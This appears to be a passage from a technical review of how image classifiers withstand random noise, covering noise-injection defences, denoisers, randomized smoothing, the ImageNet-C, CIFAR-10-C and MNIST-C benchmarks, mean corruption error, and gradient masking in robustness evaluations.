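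A noise defence may work only against attacks that don't account for it. Many attacks stop as soon as the image crosses the classifier's decision boundary, so a little random noise can push it back across. *Analysis of Random Perturbations* added noise to attacked images at test time and restored accuracy from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. But an attacker can move the image further past the boundary. When the attack allowed for Laplace noise, accuracy fell from 92.53% to 23.80%, even though the defence used Gaussian noise. With unlimited steps, such an attack reduced accuracy to zero.

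The 2020 paper concludes that random perturbations offer almost no protection against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, unless the network was also trained with such perturbations. Noise layers present during training held up better, but part of that may be because the noise changes on every run, which makes the network harder to attack. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise to reduce its random error. Averaging over ten draws lowered the accuracy of a network of the Random Self-Ensemble type by about 10 points, and further draws had little additional effect.

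Combining noise layers with adversarial training gave the best results in that study. None of these figures measures accuracy on noisy photographs.

### Noise shaped by the corruption

The layers described so far add independent noise to every value. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) add noise that is correlated across activations. They train a small CNN on Fashion-MNIST, run clean and corrupted versions of the training images through it, and record how the activations in the second convolutional layer differ. They use these differences to compute a covariance matrix C, which describes which activations the corruption changes together. They then freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with covariance C to the layer's activations.

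For structured noise, the penalty from the second-order expansion becomes ½ tr(CH). It applies mainly to sensitivity along the directions in which the corruption moves the activations, so the network can still use other directions.

Under random pixel noise, with the total variance of the injected noise held equal, the mean accuracies were:

| Test corruption | Structured | Own level per unit, no correlations | Same level for all units | None |
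|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 82% | 72% | 69% | 57% |

The unstructured version gained only 3 points under Gaussian noise, well within its uncertainty, while the structured version gained 23. Structure helped even more against some corruptions other than noise. For example, structured noise raised accuracy under motion blur from 30% to 64%, while unstructured noise had no effect.

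Under one strong gradient attack, accuracy was 35% with structured noise, 9% with the same noise level for all units and 0% without noise. Adversarial training did better than structured noise in a comparison at a weaker setting, with 74% accuracy against 57%.

The structured method has an advantage in these tests because C is computed from the same type and strength of corruption as the test uses. Anyone who can produce corrupted training images to compute C could also train on them directly. Preble and colleagues do not compare their method with direct training for random noise, so it is unclear whether the 82% beats ordinary noise training.

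### Does training on one kind of noise help with another?

Training with small Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise of equal variance should affect a network in nearly the same way, because the penalty (σ²/2) tr H depends on the noise only through its variance. Results for weight noise fit this well. Jacobson and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 with Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise. At the strongest noise level, accuracy was 68.00% after training with Gaussian noise, 68.27% after training with Laplace noise and 54.08% without noise training. Each output sums over hundreds or thousands of weights, so its total error is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual errors.

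With pixel noise, there is no such blending before the first layer, and early results from training on it were discouraging. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise did not help with uniform noise, although the two look alike to people.

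In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, however, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training with additive Gaussian noise generalised well to unfamiliar corruptions if they tuned the noise level carefully. With a ResNet-50, this training matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. They gained more by training a second network to produce the noise that harmed the classifier most. The two papers differ in networks, images and noise levels, so they do not contradict each other directly. Together they suggest that noise training can generalise to other corruptions, but that a poorly chosen noise level can prevent this.

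Preble and colleagues found partial transfer for structured noise. A covariance matrix from Gaussian noise also protected against impulse noise, and one from impulse noise protected against Gaussian noise, but neither gave much protection against blur or rotation. Compressing the image as a JPEG after the noise is added can also undo the benefit, as it did for the noise-trained Inception network that Ford and colleagues tested.

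In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or blur to between 0% and 100% of the training images. They tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it had trained with, so the study does not settle the question.

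For all three corruptions in the study, most of the gain in accuracy on noisy images came from corrupting the first 5% to 10% of the training images, or 2,250 to 4,500 pictures. With salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels, a network trained on clean images scored about 25%. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92%. Very strong Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.5, was harder to learn and reduced clean accuracy more when it covered a large part of the training set.

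### Putting a denoiser in front

A denoiser is a separate network that tries to restore the clean image before the classifier reads it. Its training needs clean images but no labels. The program adds noise n to an image x and adjusts the denoiser g to minimise

E‖g(x + n) − x‖²

The best possible g returns the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. When several clean images are plausible, their average is blurred, and a classifier trained on sharp images may do poorly on it. Training the classifier further on denoised images can reduce this mismatch.

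A denoiser cannot add information about the particular image, so in principle a classifier trained on noisy images could do as well without one. In practice, a denoiser is useful because it works with an existing classifier, which may take too much data and computing time to retrain.

A single pixel shows why unfamiliar noise levels cause trouble. Suppose the pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and its noisy value is y. The best estimate of the clean value is

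1 / (1 + exp(−(2y − 1)/(2σ²)))

For y = 0.7 this gives 0.90 at σ = 0.3 and 0.64 at σ = 0.6. A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.3 returns 0.90 even when σ is really 0.6. At σ = 0.6, noise pushes about 12% of black pixels above 0.7, compared with 1% at σ = 0.3, and the denoiser turns all of them nearly white. The resulting sharp false detail may disrupt a classifier more than the original grain. Using a denoiser trained at σ = 0.6 on an image with σ = 0.3 leaves the image greyer than necessary. Real denoisers also use the surrounding pixels, but they have the same problem. Training over a range of noise levels helps, and so does giving the denoiser an estimate of σ as an extra input.

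Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, take the noise level as an input and so make capable denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) puts one in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier without retraining either. The system adds Gaussian noise to the image on purpose, removes it with the diffusion model, classifies the result and repeats this many times. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the same label, with p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

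σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority prediction. This is the flat-boundary margin formula again, now as a guarantee. With σ = 0.5, it takes agreement among 84% of the copies to guarantee a distance of 0.5. The system was provably correct within that distance for 71% of the ImageNet test images. That is a result about adversarial perturbations, on pictures that were clean before the system added its own noise. It does not give the accuracy on photographs from a noisy camera.

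### Averaging over noisy copies

The benefit of averaging depends on where the noise comes from. If a chip produces new noise in every pass, or a camera takes several pictures of the same scene, averaging k results reduces the random part by a factor of √k. If the noise is already in a single stored picture, adding more noise to copies of that picture and averaging the results cannot remove the original noise, because every copy contains it.

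Averaging also makes some predictions worse. With two classes, if the network classifies an image correctly in 60% of passes, a majority vote over 11 passes is right 75% of the time. If it classifies the image correctly in only 40% of passes, the vote is right 25% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that summing over 50 passes raised accuracy by about 8 points under a weak attack and lowered it under a strong one. Without an attack, accuracy stopped improving after about ten passes, and sooner when the injected noise was weaker.

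Ten passes take ten times as much computation as one. A denoiser adds computation to each pass if it has to process every copy, and a large diffusion model can need more than the classifier it feeds. A guarantee needs many more copies, often thousands, because the program has to estimate p precisely. Noise training adds no computation at test time. It is also much faster than adversarial training, which took about ten times as long as training with noise layers in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

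## Comparing noise robustness on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet

Noise results are hard to compare when each research group makes its own noisy images. Public benchmarks help by giving everyone the same images, but their severity levels and scores still need careful interpretation.

### What the three benchmarks contain

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which contains 75 damaged versions of every validation image, one for each of 15 corruptions at five severities. Three of the corruptions are Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions but allow other distortions, including uniform noise. This exception is generous because training with mild uniform noise has nearly the same effect as training with mild Gaussian noise of equal variance.

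CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test set. The first 10,000 images in each corruption's file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5, according to the 2019 data release *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) uses 15 of 31 candidate corruptions, each at a single severity at which people can still read the digits. It includes shot and impulse noise but not additive Gaussian noise. A CNN trained on clean digits scored 98.26% under shot noise and 95.20% under impulse noise, but only 56.33% on shifted digits, so an average over MNIST-C is a poor measure of noise robustness. The published average of 91.21% also counts the clean images as a sixteenth entry, and without them it is 90.68%.

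On MNIST-C's impulse noise, the same CNN beat both of Cohen and Gilmore's CNNs, the plain one (41.7%) and the one with the ConwayNet rule (83.5%). A large gain over one baseline therefore doesn't show that a design beats ordinary networks in general.

### Severity 5 is not the same noise everywhere

The Python library yamle contains an adaptation of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, with separate noise levels for small and large images. The level is σ on the 0–1 pixel scale for Gaussian noise and the share of values replaced for impulse noise.

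| Severity | Gaussian σ, CIFAR-10-C | Gaussian σ, ImageNet-C | Impulse, CIFAR-10-C | Impulse, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 7% | 27% |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between the two weakest levels in ImageNet-C. For shot noise, the code draws a random photon count with mean cx, where x is the pixel's brightness, and divides it by c, so the variance is x/c. At severity 5, c is 50 for CIFAR and 3 for ImageNet, so the noise on a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of 0.10 for CIFAR and 0.41 for ImageNet before clipping.

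On MNIST, the same severity number can mean different noise levels, even for a single kind of noise. At severity 5, the yamle code would add noise with σ = 0.10 to a 28 × 28 image, but Cohen and Gilmore use the ImageNet levels for their digits, so their severity 5 is σ = 0.38.

ImageNet-C's noise has a larger σ than CIFAR-10-C's, but it is not proportionally harder. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 CIFAR image. Averaging it in 7 × 7 blocks would shrink it to CIFAR size and divide σ by 7, from 0.38 to 0.054, which is below CIFAR-10-C's severity 2. But this averaging also removes detail that a network may need to tell similar dog breeds apart.

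The code clips pixels to the range 0 to 1 after adding the noise. At σ = 0.38, clipping changes 19% of the values in a mid-grey area and lowers the noise's actual standard deviation to about 0.32. At σ = 0.10, it hardly affects mid-grey pixels.

### Mean corruption error

Accuracy on noisy images is the simplest score and often the one a user cares about, but it also tends to be higher for networks that are more accurate on clean images. The accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy, removes that advantage but favours weak networks, because they have less accuracy to lose.

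Mean corruption error, or mCE, combines all the corruptions. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate at severity s of corruption c. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

and mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich published these values for networks trained only on clean images:

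| Network | Clean error | Gaussian CE | Shot CE | Impulse CE | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 91 | 95 | 88.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 82 | 83 | 88 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87 | 88 | 91 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 82 | 83 | 76.7 |

An mCE of 100 corresponds to AlexNet's level of error, which is better than chance. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of ImageNet-C images, so AlexNet must misclassify roughly 79%, and a network that guesses would have an mCE of about 126 or slightly more. Batch normalisation lowered VGG-19's error under all three kinds of noise, although it often makes networks less tolerant of noise inside them.

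The relative version subtracts clean error first:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It is more accurate than AlexNet on damaged images, but its accuracy drops further from its level on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The relative score may understate ResNet-50's robustness, however, because AlexNet starts at 56.5% accuracy and cannot lose as much as ResNet-50, which starts at 76.1%.

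mCE values are comparable only if they are computed with the same baseline and images. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of Tamil handwriting, divides by the errors of a VGG-16, while Mu and Gilmer divide by those of their own CNN. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C test, and reports the plain average error alongside mCE.

### The area under a robustness curve

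A robustness curve plots accuracy against the noise level σ, and the area under it summarises accuracy over a range of noise levels. Which network ranks higher can depend on where that range ends. Suppose network A scores 90% up to σ = 0.2 and 10% beyond it, while network B scores 70% up to σ = 0.4. A leads 90% to 70% when accuracy is averaged from 0 to 0.2, but B leads 70% to 50% when it is averaged from 0 to 0.4.

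Rescaling a curve can also hide the damage done by mild noise. Levene and Harris measure the error of predicted probabilities instead of accuracy, fit an S-shaped curve to it and rescale the curve to run from 0 to 1, so their index compares only the shapes of the curves. It ranks a small model of cancer deaths as the most robust of five models and an MNIST network as the least. But the cancer model's error doubled at a noise level of 0.055, while the MNIST network's doubled at 0.153. The cancer model scores well because its error eventually grows so large that the early damage looks small beside it, which makes the index a poor guide to which model withstands mild noise.

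### Accuracy above chance

A noisy accuracy of 30% means more on a thousand classes than on ten. Chance-adjusted retention takes this into account:

retention = (noisy − chance) / (clean − chance)

It is 1 if noise does no harm and 0 if the network does no better than guessing. It can be slightly negative.

| | Ten classes | Thousand classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 80% |
| Noisy accuracy | 30% | 30% |
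| Accuracy drop | 69 points | 50 points |
| Chance accuracy | 10% | 0.1% |
| Retention | 20/89 = 22% | 29.9/79.9 = 37% |

Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, the wide residual network has a retention of 79% with the ConwayNet rule and 73% without it, so the rule looks useful on this measure too.

Retention should not replace noisy accuracy. A ten-class network whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36% retains 87% of its advantage over guessing, while one that falls from 95% to 70% retains only 71%, but the second is far more useful. Retention also doesn't correct for the difficulty of the noise, so a higher value on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C may only reflect CIFAR's smaller σ.

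### A fair test

Noise should be added to pixels on the 0–1 scale, before normalisation, because networks divide by different constants. The noisy pixels should then be clipped and rounded to 8 bits, as they would be in an image file. Noise can be added before resizing to imitate a noisy camera, or after resizing to give every network the same σ at its input.

Fixed noisy images make results repeatable, but researchers can gradually tune their designs to one set of files. ImageNet-C users download finished files, according to the official instructions copied on ecosyste.ms. Generating fresh noise avoids this tuning but adds a small random error. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about half a percentage point. With the 1,000 MNIST images that Levene and Harris used, it is 1.6 points. They redraw the noise many times and take the error level that 95% of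 the draws stay below, which is more cautious than taking the average. Repeated draws matter most for weight noise, because a single draw affects the predictions for every image.

Differences between training runs are often larger. In Kim and colleagues' pooling tests on aircraft pictures, accuracy on noisy images varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 3 points. With five runs of each design, the difference between two designs is still uncertain by about 2 points, so a 3-point gap could be due to chance.

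A fair comparison also uses the same data augmentation for both designs and matches them on clean accuracy or training time. These two ways of matching can give opposite answers, as they did for Cohen and Gilmore's MLPs, so the comparison needs to include both results.

At least one kind of test noise should be absent from training, because a network can look robust to a noise simply because it was trained on it. Mu and Gilmer trained their CNN further on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. On average, accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. For impulse noise, it rose from 95.20% to 95.79%, although the training set included other kinds of noise. Training on impulse noise itself gave 98.72%.

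The noise should also become strong enough to bring accuracy down to chance. In *uTHCD-C*, ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scored 97.82% on clean characters and 97.81% at σ = 30 (about 0.12 on the 0–1 scale), so the test doesn't show how much noise it takes to make the network fail. No public benchmark covers the whole range from clean images to pure noise on every dataset, so Cohen and Gilmore add four levels beyond ImageNet-C's five, up to σ = 1.20.

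Training runs that end in NaN should be reported separately. Suppose three of ten runs fail this way and the other seven average 80% accuracy. Reporting only the 80% hides the risk of failure. Scoring each failure as a random guess among ten classes (10%) lowers the average to 59%, which represents neither the successful runs nor the failed ones. Writing "80% in seven runs, NaN in three" gives both the accuracy and the failure rate.

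### When a missing gradient looks like robustness

Gradient-based attacks change each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. If the computed gradient is zero, the attack leaves the image unchanged. A test program then records a failed attack, even if a small change would have fooled the network.

Very confident networks can produce such gradients through rounding. If the correct logit is 110 higher than all the others, 32-bit softmax returns exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the gradient at every logit is zero. Rounding pixels to black or white has a similar effect, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged.

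One early defence, defensive distillation, worked partly in this way. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust ART* that it hides the gradient by changing the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits. A network trained at a high temperature learns large logits to compensate. When the temperature returns to 1 for testing, those logits push the probabilities to 0 and 1.

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, count an attack as successful if the gradient is zero for some or all of the image's pixels. Their method trains a network on a distribution of noisy inputs by calculating how its spread changes from layer to layer. On MNIST, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, their best network kept 85% accuracy under this strict rule, compared with 14% after ordinary training, so a lack of gradients cannot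 explain its advantage.

The rule can underrate a network, since some pixels may really have no influence on the prediction. It also misses gradients that are non-zero but point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Petersen and colleagues partly address this by attacking with two different losses and using the more damaging one. Gradient-free attacks are another useful check.

Testing a classifier on random noise takes little compute and can reveal a failed gradient attack. A working attack should lower accuracy more than random noise of the same length, so if Gaussian noise lowers it more, the attack has probably failed. Accuracy under random noise doesn't depend on gradients, so a failure of the gradient attack cannot inflate it.

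### From RobustART to current vision models

RobustART, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, was an early attempt to compare architectures fairly. It covers 49 published designs with matched training settings on ImageNet, plus more than 1,200 designs from an automated search. At similar sizes, CNNs did best on what they call natural noise, followed by transformers and then MLP-Mixers, which combine image patches using only fully connected layers. Under adversarial attack, transformers did best and CNNs did worst.

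"Natural noise" here includes ImageNet-C, which contains blur and weather effects, and collections of difficult but undamaged photographs. All of the top five networks on ImageNet-C were CNNs, but the score, 1 − mCE, doesn't correct for clean accuracy, and the top two, ResNeXt-101 and WideResNet-101, were also first and second on clean images. Matched training settings can also favor CNNs, because a recipe that suits them may leave transformers undertrained. The ranking is good evidence about those networks under that recipe, but it doesn't show that convolution itself protects against random noise.

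Training on far more data has since changed the results. *DINOv3* (2025) compares a transformer that learned from unlabeled images with several rivals, freezing each network and training only a linear classifier on top. DINOv3 had the best ImageNet-C score, although its ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 0.7 to 0.9 points below that of two rivals trained on captioned images, so clean accuracy doesn't explain its lead over those two. The score covers all 15 corruptions, so the advantage under noise alone could be larger or smaller.

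*SwordBench* (2026) tests whether networks detect particular concepts in a picture, and reports results for individual kinds of noise. CLIP's accuracy fell visibly at severity 3 (σ = 0.18) and above for Gaussian noise, and at severity 4 and above for shot noise. Of 19 corruptions, only these two caused consistent drops across several networks. Random noise therefore remains a weakness of large pretrained models, at least on this task. On Tamil characters, *uTHCD-C* found that architectures differed most under Gaussian and shot noise.

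### Architecture, pretraining data or augmentation?

Comparing finished models seldom shows why one is more robust, because the models usually differ in several ways. DINOv3, for example, differs from competing models in size, training data and training objective. Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 networks, but these also differ in both design and training recipe, so the pairs that differ only in image size are more informative than the overall ranking.

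Changes to a single part are easier to interpret. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide several, starting from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7:

| Change | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| Architecture: ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 |
| Architecture and size: ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 |
| Augmentation: pictures repainted in other styles | not given | 69.3 |
| Preprocessing: local contrast adjustment | 23.55% | 74.5 |

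ResNeXt, which splits each convolution into parallel groups, lowers mCE by 8.5. Adding repainted pictures to the training set lowers it by 7.4 with the architecture unchanged. Both figures are averages over all corruptions. Because the two effects are similar in size, it is unclear which one helped when a comparison changes both architecture and training data. For noise alone, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network processing the image at several scales clearly outperformed ResNets, despite slightly lower accuracy on clean images. This fits the idea that averaging over larger areas suppresses pixel noise.

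The effect of pretraining data is the hardest to isolate, because few groups can afford to retrain a large model. A clean experiment would train two architectures on two datasets with two augmentation recipes, for a total of eight combinations, or 40 networks with five runs of each. It could also show whether the effects depend on one another, for instance whether a transformer gains more from extra data than a CNN.

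### Which MNIST findings hold on ImageNet?

Some findings about noise on MNIST have been through tests on ImageNet, while others have support only from small images.

| Finding on MNIST | Largest images in the tests |
|---|---|
| Training on noisy images helps | ImageNet |
| Random perturbations must be far longer than adversarial ones | ImageNet |
| One flipped exponent bit can ruin a network | ImageNet |
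| The ConwayNet rule helps under noise | CIFAR-10 |
| Giving sensitive layers more repeated calculations helps | CIFAR-10 |
| Under very heavy noise, MLPs learn class averages | MNIST and similar sets |
| Noise in early hidden layers does more damage | MNIST, small sigmoid MLPs |

The evidence for noise training is especially direct because Rusak and colleagues tested it on MNIST-C and ImageNet-C. Their learned noise did better than ordinary noise augmentation on both.

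Results on MNIST may not generalise to photographs, as adversarial training shows. On MNIST-C's impulse noise, Mu and Gilmer's three adversarially trained CNNs scored between 50% and 57%, compared with 95% for their ordinary CNN. Like Ford and colleagues, they think this is probably because such networks threshold the pixels into black and white. Earlier work had found that adversarial training improves robustness on CIFAR-10-C. On Tiny ImageNet, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that with a related defence, small random changes altered the prediction about 41% less often. Thresholding is much less useful on photographs because they have many intermediate brightness values.
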